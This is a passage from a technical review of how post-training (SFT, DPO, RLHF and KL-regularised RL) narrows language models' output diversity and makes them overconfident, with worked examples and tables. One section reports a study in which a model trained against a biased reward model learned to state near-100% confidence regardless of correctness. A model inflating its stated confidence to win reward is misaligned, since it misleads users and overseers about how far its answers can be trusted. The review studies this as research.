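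A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in reply to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition it found is real.

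Counting ideas gives a clearer picture. Of the 2,150 time metaphors from the original study's models, 90% compared time to a river. People like that metaphor too, and neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after SFT, both in wording and in embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no difference. Summaries of different posts became only slightly more alike. The team found no meaningful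 difference in diversity on general instructions, possibly because the measures work best on short texts.

The experiment didn't include the base model, so it can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. Raising the KL coefficient β made summaries of the same post less varied, which fits poorly with the target-distribution account. A large enough β should bring the exact target back to the SFT model and its diversity. This suggests that training had not reached the target.

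### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with several fine-tuned versions, including successive stages of an open training recipe called Tulu 3.

In one experiment, each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until 1,500 answers had been collected. The fine-tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The base models already favoured 7 slightly, so fine-tuning seems to have amplified an existing preference.

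When asked for ten numbers at once, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models spread their choices more evenly than the base model, partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats. The base models' sequences did too, but the fine-tuned models' sequences most often had none. Entropy over the eleven numbers would not have shown this difference in repeats.

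The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could read their move probabilities, so predictable play lost points. In hide-and-seek, the score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, and a perfectly random player would average 71. The 8-billion-parameter base model scored 34, and its score fell to −18 after SFT, −50 after DPO and −55 after the final reinforcement learning stage.

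In a small poetry contest on four topics, human judges always chose a base-model poem as the most original and never chose one as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). A reward model fitted to preferences like these would reward originality very little.

### Dividing the loss between stages

Karouzos and colleagues followed two lines of Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, measuring diversity by embedding distance. The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity in SFT and another 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The Instruct line, which answers directly, lost 38%, 23% and 5% in those stages.

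Dividing the change at each stage by the total loss puts these figures and West and Potts's game scores on a common scale. A negative number means the stage restored some diversity or, in the games, made play less predictable.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, embedding distance | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, embedding distance | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| Tulu 3 8B, hide-and-seek | 58% | 36% | 6% |
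| Tulu 3 70B, hide-and-seek | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Tulu 3 8B, rock-paper-scissors | 21% | 51% | 28% |
| Tulu 3 70B, rock-paper-scissors | 34% | 68% | −2% |

SFT accounts for more than half of the loss in four of the six rows, and DPO does in the other two. Reinforcement learning usually adds little to the loss, though it can add more on individual tasks. In the Instruct line, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

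The order of the stages affects these shares, because earlier stages have more diversity to remove. DPO may seem to remove little in the Think line only because little remained after SFT. In the Instruct line, SFT started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, so training on broader data restored some of it.

The Olmo 3 developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO, and the resulting models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. But they answered only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 93% for the finished Think model, so they may have kept their diversity partly because they learned less.

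### Why reverse KL can't explain the loss in SFT

SFT minimises forward KL, so reverse KL can't explain the diversity lost at this stage. The example answers are a more likely cause. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million solutions written by two models, and a model that imitates two similar teachers perfectly will have about as little diversity as they do. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think models' written reasoning, accuracy fell on many tasks but almost no diversity returned, so the reasoning format did not make the answers alike.

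Reverse KL could still have contributed indirectly. One of the two teachers, DeepSeek's R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have narrowed its answers before they became training data.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained models on a narrow target. They used everyday dilemmas with two answers, each reflecting a different cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, and trained the models to choose the same side every time. Because each question has a single target label, the exact optimum of SFT gives that label a probability of one. Early in the first pass through the data, the models were choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions.

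With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, and at recognising which answer took that side. Llama 3.1's scores on both tasks fell almost to zero. A short round of training on recognition questions raised both scores above 90% and left the model's default choice mostly unchanged. A model can therefore sometimes give a wider range of answers than its defaults suggest.

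DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and weaker KL penalties made both effects worse. Dierking and colleagues ran the methods separately rather than one after another, so we can't use their results to work out how much diversity is lost at each stage.

### Fine-tuning on varied human answers

If narrow data cause narrow models, SFT on varied data should make models' outputs more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and contained one survey question.

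The diversity measure is the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. It equals the sum of the answers' squared probabilities, so a 60/40 split gives 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the C of human answers. R = 1 means the model is as varied as people, and R = 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a ratio close to 1. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the ratios for all four stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio away from 1. On the US General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it returned to near 1.

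A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right answers, because a model that splits 30/70 has the same C as a population that splits 70/30. Skobelev and colleagues also measured how much probability would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The median amount fell from 32–76% to 6–11%.

They repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, comparing the structure of the programs. Before SFT, the Qwen models' programs varied more than the human ones, and the Gemma models' programs varied less. SFT moved both towards the human level.

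Their theory explains why a model trained on limited data can err in either direction. Let p be the target's probabilities for each answer, and b the average error in the model's probabilities over many independent training runs. Then

average C(model) − C(target) = variance between runs + sum of b² + 2 × sum of (p × b)

Only the third term can be negative. Suppose the target is 70/30. If half the runs produce 90/10 and half produce 50/50, the average is exactly right and b is zero, but the average C is 0.66 instead of 0.58. The variance alone makes a typical run too concentrated. If every run instead produces 60/40, there is no variance, the sum of b² is 0.02 and the third term is −0.08, so C falls to 0.52 and the model is too varied.

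The formula was tested on two artificial languages with known probabilities, with 10,000 small models trained on each. Errors occurred in both directions. In the runs meant to resemble fine-tuning, the models began with a strong preference for a few common tokens. Most of their excess concentration came from variance and squared bias, even when the third term added to it.

They also proved that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from target to model. SFT reduces this divergence, and a model that gets close enough to its target must have about the right diversity. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two values of C differ by at most 0.1. The guarantee is weak for long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the bound no longer limits the difference.

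### Estimation error and error built into the objective

In preference training, the objective's exact optimum π* may itself be less varied than people's answers. Skobelev and colleagues handle this by splitting the excess concentration into two parts:

average C(model) − C(people) = [average C(model) − C(π*)] + [C(π*) − C(people)]

The first bracket contains the errors from limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. The second is built into the objective.

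In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred A, the reference model matched them, and β = 0.1 gave a target distribution with 98.9% of its probability on A. C is 0.52 for the people and 0.977 for the target. Suppose training stops when the model puts 95% on A, so its C is 0.905. The first bracket is then −0.072 and the second is +0.457. The model is far too concentrated even though training stopped short of the target, and further training toward the target would concentrate it more.

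As Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge, the split is only bookkeeping. They did no preference training, so they did not measure either part for RLHF or DPO. The share of matching pairs among samples from the filtering test described earlier would estimate the missing quantity, C(π*).

### Do lost diversity and overconfidence occur together?

When the right answer is a distribution, too little diversity and overconfidence can be the same fault. If 60% of a group choose A and a model gives A a probability of 95%, the model's answers are too uniform, and it is also overconfident about what a random member of the group would say.

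On questions with one right answer, a model can lose diversity without becoming worse calibrated. On GSM8K, about 53% of the Olmo 3 base model's samples were correct, but the most common of its sixteen answers to each question was right about 80% of the time. If we measure the model's confidence by the share of samples that give the most common answer, its average confidence was at most 73%. That share equals the share of correct samples on the 80% of questions where the most common answer was right, and it can't exceed 100% on the rest. The base model was therefore underconfident by at least 7 percentage points. About 94% of the finished Think model's samples were correct, and its most common answer was right about 93% of the time. Its average confidence was therefore at least 94%, which makes it slightly overconfident, by at most 7 points. The Think model had lost most of its diversity,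 but its confidence was no further from its accuracy than the base model's.

Part of the diversity was lost because models gave fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues isolated this part by measuring diversity among correct answers only. With that restriction, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints. The part of the loss that comes from fewer wrong answers reflects higher accuracy, so it is no reason to expect overconfidence.

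The two faults can coincide on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. Taking the most common of sixteen answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer, because a model's answers tended to repeat the same misconception. Accuracy fell for every model, including the base model, so fine-tuning can't be the whole cause.

None of these studies measured calibration and diversity at the same training stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest, since it separates the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished answers. It found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. The public Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow a direct test of whether overconfidence and lost diversity have the same cause. If they do, the stages that remove the most variety among correct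 answers should also add the most overconfidence.

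## Does training reach its target, or collapse on the way?

When every correct answer earns the same reward, the exact target keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. A model that starts with two common correct answers and ends with one has therefore missed its target. Under the hypothesis, such misses come from the known errors of approximate inference, but sampling noise or a bug in the training code can produce the same result.

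### A flexible model has no need to drop peaks

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) is another paper that blames lost diversity on the mode-seeking of reverse KL.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues use a small simulation to examine whether training reaches its target or collapses. A single Gaussian behaved as textbooks describe, settling on one mode under reverse KL and spreading across the modes under forward KL. But an approximation with a separate probability for every outcome could match the whole target under either divergence. A language model is much closer to this second case, since it can answer "1" 60% of the time and "2" 40%.

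This argument is limited because a network can match the target only if some setting of its weights expresses it. On a hard mathematics problem, the target keeps the right answers and removes nearly all the wrong ones, so only a network that can solve the problem could match it.

Training also stops after a limited number of steps. That alone doesn't explain lost variety among correct answers, because the reference model and the target give those answers the same relative probabilities, as does every point on a direct path between them. Training therefore loses variety only if it leaves that path.

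The most serious limit is that one network serves all prompts. Suppose it can't tell two kinds of question apart. Answer A is right on 60% of them, answer B is right on the other 40%, and the reference model gives each answer half its probability. At β = 0.1, the exact target puts more than 99.99% on the right answer to every question, but the network has to give all the questions the same probabilities. The best compromise depends on the divergence:

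- Minimising the average forward KL to these targets gives A 60%, which is calibrated.
- Minimising the average reverse KL, as RLHF does, gives A odds of e² to 1, or 88%. At β = 0.001 the odds are e²⁰⁰ to 1.

The textbook error returns here because the network can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which restricts the family of distributions it can represent. Reverse KL then favours the majority answer, making the model overconfident. The jump in confidence on TriviaQA, where GRPO pushed a model's judgements of its own answers towards 0 or 1, is consistent with this. The error doesn't explain why a model would drop one of two answers that are both always right, since their average rewards are equal.

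### The "1 or 2" experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues tested that situation with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random and answer in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 in that format, and anything else earned 0. Most runs reached nearly full reward. Of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty, which covered several random seeds and values of β, all but one ended up giving only one of the two numbers.

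Whether these runs missed the target depends on how strongly the base model preferred "1", and the paper reports only that "1" was the more likely answer. If the base odds were 99 to 1, one in every hundred valid answers should be "2", and a run that seemed to have collapsed onto "1" might be exactly on target. If the odds were 3 to 1, a quarter of the valid answers should be "2", and the same run would be far off target.

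Most of the collapsed runs ended on "1", but some ended on "2". The runs that ended on "2" must have missed the target, whatever the base odds were, because a target that keeps the base model's preference for "1" can't consist almost entirely of "2"s. They are therefore an exception to the account on the project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which describes collapse as the natural result of matching the target.

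The remedy tested in the same experiment makes the other runs harder to interpret. It gives the rarer correct answer a bonus of β times the logarithm of the reference odds. At β = 0.001 and odds of 10 to 1, the bonus is only 0.0023, yet many runs with the remedy produced both numbers about equally often. If a bonus this small can balance two answers, the ordinary KL penalty should have been able to hold them at the reference proportions, since its effect is of similar size. Perhaps the base odds were very lopsided, or perhaps the training divided rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, which magnifies tiny differences when the rewards are otherwise equal. Sampling the base model a few hundred times and counting its answers would show how many runs missed their target.

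### How small imbalances grow

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, propose a mechanism for losing correct answers when there is no KL penalty. It has four steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers, and likelier answers appear more often. Even equally likely answers rarely appear in equal numbers.
2. Every correct sample adds the same push, so an answer that appears three times gets three times the push of an answer that appears once.
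3. The update widens the gap in probability, which makes the next group more uneven on average.
4. An answer that becomes rare enough stops appearing in the samples. It then gets no push at all and loses probability as the others gain.

A model with one adjustable score per answer can illustrate this. Suppose "1" and "2" are both correct and have a probability of 25% each, and a wrong answer has the other 50%. A group of eight samples contains three "1"s, one "2" and four wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct sample counts +1 and each wrong one −1. If each sample moves its answer's score by 0.1, the scores change by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4. The new probabilities are 35.6% for "1", 29.1% for "2" and 35.3% for the wrong answer. The next group will contain 2.8 "1"s and 2.3 "2"s on average, so "1" is likely to pull further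 ahead, even though its initial lead was due to chance.

If "2" later falls to 1%, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no "2". Recovery is then unlikely but possible, although Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible at this stage. An occasional "2" still earns its full reward.

They checked the mechanism on a small artificial problem with three correct answers, where they could read every probability throughout training. GRPO concentrated on the correct answer that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, it still collapsed onto one, and which one was random. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also shows, in a toy model, that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries early on.

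Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which you draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. Their result is stronger than this comparison suggests. In an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so normally neither colour's share falls to zero. The expected share of red also stays at one half, whereas in their model the odds in favour of the leading answer grow on average.

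### Collapse without sampling noise

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the odds would grow even with perfect exploration and no noise. They study smooth gradient ascent on the average reward, again with one score per answer. The advantage a of an answer is its reward minus the model's average reward, and for any two answers

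rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

If two answers are correct, they have the same advantage, so the likelier one gains probability faster. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but the two probabilities can move apart only while the model still gives some wrong answers. If every answer the model gives earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities stop changing.

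The equation can be solved exactly for a model that starts with 30% on "1", 20% on "2" and 50% on a wrong answer. No random sampling is involved:

| Accuracy | Share of correct answers that are "1" | Odds of "1" against "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 69% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 99% | 83% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 12.8 to 1 |

The odds grow without limit, but more and more slowly. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy takes seven to eight times as long as reaching 99%. Collapse is therefore inevitable only if training continues forever without a KL penalty.

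These figures are consistent with the proof by Huang and colleagues that an ideal training step leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged. The proof applies to a step that adjusts the probabilities directly, while gradient ascent adjusts the scores and raises an answer's score in proportion to how likely the answer already is. Neither calculation transfers exactly to a real network, which has no separate score for each answer because all its answers depend on the same weights.

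Adding a KL penalty pulls the odds back towards 1.5 to 1. At 99% accuracy, training pushes the log-odds apart in the equation at a rate of 0.0065. With β = 0.001, the penalty pulls them together at a rate of 0.00036, 18 times weaker. The penalty eventually outweighs this push, because the push fades as wrong answers disappear. But removing most of the imbalance would take at least thirty times as long as reaching 99% accuracy. A run with a small β can therefore stop long before it reaches its target, even if the target is right.

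This drift never changes which correct answer has the highest probability, so it can't explain the "1 or 2" runs that ended on "2" on its own. Those runs probably needed sampling noise as well.

### Noise that accumulates

Sampling noise can reduce the variety of a model's answers even when no answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues study this in iterative self-distillation, where a model repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on them. This is the same as giving every answer a reward of 1 without subtracting the average reward. On average, a training step doesn't change the weights, but sampling noise still lowers the model's entropy.

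Suppose a model gives "1" and "2" equal probability, and each training step raises the log-odds of the sampled answer by one minus its probability. After one step, the model gives 62% probability to whichever answer it sampled. Averaged over the two possible samples, the probability of "1" is still 50%, but in both cases the entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.663.

Huang and colleagues also reversed the reward, so that every sampled answer was penalised. Common answers then receive the most penalties, which seems bound to even out the probabilities. The entropy fell anyway. The table shows why, for a model that now gives "1" a probability of 62%:

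| Reward for every answer | Entropy if it samples "1" (62% of the time) | Entropy if it samples "2" (38%) | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.605 | 0.691 | 0.638 |
| −1 | 0.691 | 0.557 | 0.641 |

With the reversed reward, entropy usually rises a little, but the less frequent falls are large enough to outweigh the rises. Huang and colleagues also observed rare, pronounced falls in their experiment.

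Their proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the weights along each update, meaning that its curve must bend downwards. In this example, entropy is concave only until one answer's probability reaches about 82%, so the proof doesn't cover the last stage of collapse to a single answer.

Noise accumulates because each step's target is the model produced by the previous step. In SFT the examples stay fixed, so a step that overshoots doesn't move the target. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own samples, but subtracting the group's average reward cancels the update when all the samples are right. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, methods of this kind consistently slowed the loss of entropy, and the runs ended with similar rewards on the training set.

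### What falling entropy measures

Researchers often call the problem entropy collapse because entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues summarise an analysis by Cui and colleagues, who found that entropy falls when a model's more likely choices also have higher advantages. Entropy therefore falls whenever a model that is mostly right becomes right more often, which is what developers want.

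Huang and colleagues separate this harmless part from the rest. If a fraction ρ of answers is right, then

total entropy = entropy of right versus wrong + ρ × entropy among right answers + (1 − ρ) × entropy among wrong answers

When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, the entropy among wrong answers was usually several times higher than among right ones. Higher accuracy alone therefore lowers the total entropy, as in the earlier example with four equally likely right answers. Good alternatives are lost only if the entropy among right answers, the middle term, falls.

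### When the code optimises something else

Computing the exact KL divergence between two language models requires summing over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that several popular implementations correctly estimate the divergence but not its gradient, which is what training uses.

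Two estimators of the KL divergence from the reference model are common. K1 is log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the sampled text under the model in training and the reference model. K3 is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), which has the same average but usually varies less between samples. Developers can subtract either one from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

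Suppose the reference model gives "1" and "2" 50% each and the model in training gives them 80% and 20%. Both estimators average 0.193, the true divergence. The average gradients differ, as the middle column shows. A positive number moves the model back towards the reference. The last column is from Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, who trained language models on mathematics with each version:

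| Version | Average gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Collapse |

K1 in the loss adds noise but on average doesn't pull the model towards the reference, so training has in effect no KL penalty, whatever the value of β. Shah and colleagues saw instability at three of the four values of β they tried with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

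Putting K3 in the reward pushes this model away from the reference. K3 is 0.095 for "1" and 0.584 for "2", because it is largest for answers that the model gives much less often than the reference does. Subtracting it from the reward therefore penalizes "2" more than "1" and makes "2" even rarer. "Collapse" in the table means that training broke down, not that measured diversity fell, but the example suggests that this version could destroy diversity too.

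GRPO popularised using K3 in the loss. For single-step answers, Tang and Munos show that its average gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, so training moves towards the forward penalty's target instead of the intended one. In a small simulation with a known solution, training converged to the forward penalty's target. For long texts, the usual token-by-token version doesn't follow the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole texts.

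This substitution changes how much probability low-reward answers get. But for single-step answers, it can't explain why equally rewarded answers disappear, because the forward penalty also preserves their reference proportions. In the "1 or 2" experiment, runs collapsed under both penalties.

Training can fall short of its target even when the code is correct. In Tang and Munos's simulation, the model trained with the correct gradient moved closer to the target but stopped short of it. Using more samples per step brought it closer.

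PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. They compare a token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the batch, and stop reinforcing the token once the ratio passes a limit such as 1.2. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the vocabulary contains many rare tokens, this ratio can be a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.1% reaches the limit after gaining 0.02 percentage points, while a token at 90% can never reach it, because even a probability of 100% would give a ratio of only 1.11.

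Clipping can therefore limit the growth of a rare good token without limiting a dominant one. But it could also slow a collapse, because in the model with one score per answer, the likelier of two correct answers gains faster and so can reach the limit first. The arithmetic doesn't show which effect is larger in a real model.

Large training runs often use samples from a slightly older copy of the model, which adds another error. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four versions in the table then gives a correct gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) proposes an objective meant to handle the KL term correctly with such samples.

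### Inference errors and optimisation errors

Only one of these mechanisms is a variational error in the textbook sense. It occurs when a network can't tell questions apart, so no setting of its weights matches every target, and minimising reverse KL produces an overconfident compromise. A network that distinguishes more questions should reduce this error, but better optimisation of the same network won't.

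Self-reinforcing collapse is harder to classify because it also happens in variational inference. The Gaussian mixture that Soletskyi and colleagues trained could lose a peak in much the same way. But Lochab and colleagues found the same collapse without a KL penalty, when there is no prior and no posterior to approximate. The collapse comes from a model learning from its own samples, and variational inference is one example of such learning.

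Noise also accumulates in stochastic optimisation generally, including in self-distillation, where every answer has the same reward and there is nothing to infer. Larger groups of samples should reduce this noise, but they wouldn't stop the drift that occurs even without noise. The faulty KL estimators are a separate problem, since they either replace the target or remove the pull towards it. Computing the intended target exactly would reveal no fault in it.

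We don't know how much these mechanisms matter in practice. Those that depend on a model training on its own samples can't explain the diversity that Olmo 3 lost during SFT, which used fixed examples. The reinforcement learning stage, where they should be strongest, changed average diversity only slightly. To measure the collapse directly, researchers would need to track the relative frequencies of the correct answers through training, repeat the run with several seeds and group sizes, and compare the results with exact samples from the target.

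## What else could explain the overconfidence?

Several explanations of overconfidence don't depend on a theory of inference. Researchers have blamed the loss function, the people who judge responses, the reward models fitted to their judgements, how benchmarks score answers, and the chat format in which a model reports its confidence. Some of these explanations compete with the inference account, while others only identify why the reward is faulty, and training towards the target π* would pass that fault on to the model.

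### Training without a proper scoring rule

Log loss, as a proper scoring rule, explains why base models' probabilities for single tokens are calibrated. It is harder to see why a model's confidence in the meaning of a whole answer should also match its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. They measure this confidence by drawing 50 responses to a question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group. Their argument has three steps:

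1. Suppose that on some set of questions the largest group holds 70% of the samples but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its share to 60% would reduce the average log loss by 0.023. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.
2. Pre-training finds any reduction in loss that is easy to learn. This is an assumption, though earlier theorems lend it some support.
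3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide between meanings, because it has to start shifting probability at the first token. The proof here concerns what a small circuit could compute, which is weaker than a proof about what training finds.

Base models should therefore be calibrated when they answer directly. This doesn't follow when a model reasons first, because its final answer is then hard to predict from the question. The argument also doesn't cover training with RLHF, DPO or RLVR.

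More than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters had mostly consistent results. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and larger ones were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems, as the Olmo 3 base model was on GSM8K. Many fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

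The most useful comparison is between the base Mistral-7B model, the model after SFT, and the model after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is what we would expect if the training loss explains the miscalibration, because SFT still uses log loss on example answers and DPO does not.

The theory's main weakness is that it explains when models should be calibrated but not what happens otherwise. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a calibrated model trained by reinforcement learning. A model no longer trained with a proper loss could just as well become underconfident. The Mistral comparison changed the data as well as the loss, and it covers only one family of models.

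The reward can explain why the miscalibration is toward overconfidence. On questions that a model can't tell apart, a reward for correctness acts as the naive scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A KL penalty reduces this effect only slightly. If answer A is right on 70% of those questions and a calibrated reference model gives it 70%, the trained model maximizes its penalized reward at β = 0.1 by giving A a probability of 99.2%.

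DPO's loss is also a log loss, so it is a proper score for predicting which of two responses a person will choose. The overconfidence comes from β, which at small values turns a calibrated 70% prediction into near-certainty about the preferred response. For DPO, then, "the loss is no longer proper for answers" and "the target is too narrow" describe the same fault.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

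In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined the reward model as a possible source of overconfidence. They took pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models and added a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each response. When the two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high confidence score, whether the response was good or bad. A language model trained on such a reward can increase it by stating more confidence, regardless of whether its answer is correct.

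They then trained Llama3-8B with PPO. One run used ordinary prompts. Another asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, which gave the reward model's bias something to act on. A third used the same prompts with a reward model that they had retrained to prefer high confidence only on good responses. Averaging their results over six tests, with the model answering directly, gives:

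| | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Average confidence, if all the error is overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5% | 0.426 | 94% |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 99.7% |
| The same, with the retrained reward model | 54.4% | 0.375 | 92% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for this account, since only the reward model differs between them. With the biased reward model, the language model learned to claim almost complete confidence in everything. On GSM8K its accuracy was 10.5% and its ECE was 0.895, which is the gap between that accuracy and 100% confidence.

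The second row is the best evidence against the bias as a general explanation. ECE for this model fell on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues summarise their results as showing that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. Confidence seems to have risen by about one percentage point, less than accuracy did. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose on five of the six tests, but never by more than 0.017. Preference data rarely contain stated confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues note, so the bias may have little effect in ordinary RLHF. It could still have an effect through confident prose, which they didn't measure. The model's stated confidence was already 94% before PPO began, so most of its overconfidence had another source.

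The account is also limited to the confidence a model states, so it doesn't directly explain the probabilities that GPT-4 or the Anthropic models assign to answer letters.

### People prefer familiar text

When two answers earn equal rewards, the exact target keeps them in the reference model's proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, doubt that equally good answers do earn equal rewards. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and text that a base model considers likely is usually both. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

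r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the target gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β + (α/β) log π_ref(y))

Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the two factors containing π_ref combine:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so it cancels. This leaves the reference model's probabilities raised to a power above one, which is the form of a cold posterior. Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the jokes' target probabilities are 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the power is 6.7 and the first joke gets 97%.

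The same formula would damage calibration on factual questions. If people had no way to tell which answer was right, a power of 6.7 would raise a calibrated reference model's confidence in an answer from 60% to 94%. The formula could also explain why dividing log-probabilities by 2.5 repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models, and it needs a weaker assumption than the earlier explanation. A power of 2.5 requires only that α be 1.5 times β, whereas the earlier explanation required people's preferences to match the reference model's odds exactly (α = 1).

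To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the response more likely under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

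These numbers can't go straight into the formula because *Verbalized Sampling* fits α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 (0.57/200) for the whole text. The power is then 1.03 at β = 0.1, which would hardly change anything, but 3.9 at β = 0.001. So typicality bias could be negligible or severe for long answers, depending on β and the scale of the rewards.

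α may also measure something besides bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity and completeness, and raters are supposed to reward both when they judge helpfulness. If clearer text is also more probable, part of α reflects a legitimate preference for clarity.

Where the bias is real, collecting more preferences won't remove it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward contains whatever bias the population has. They split excess concentration into parts, and this bias belongs to the part built into the objective.

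### No credit for "I don't know"

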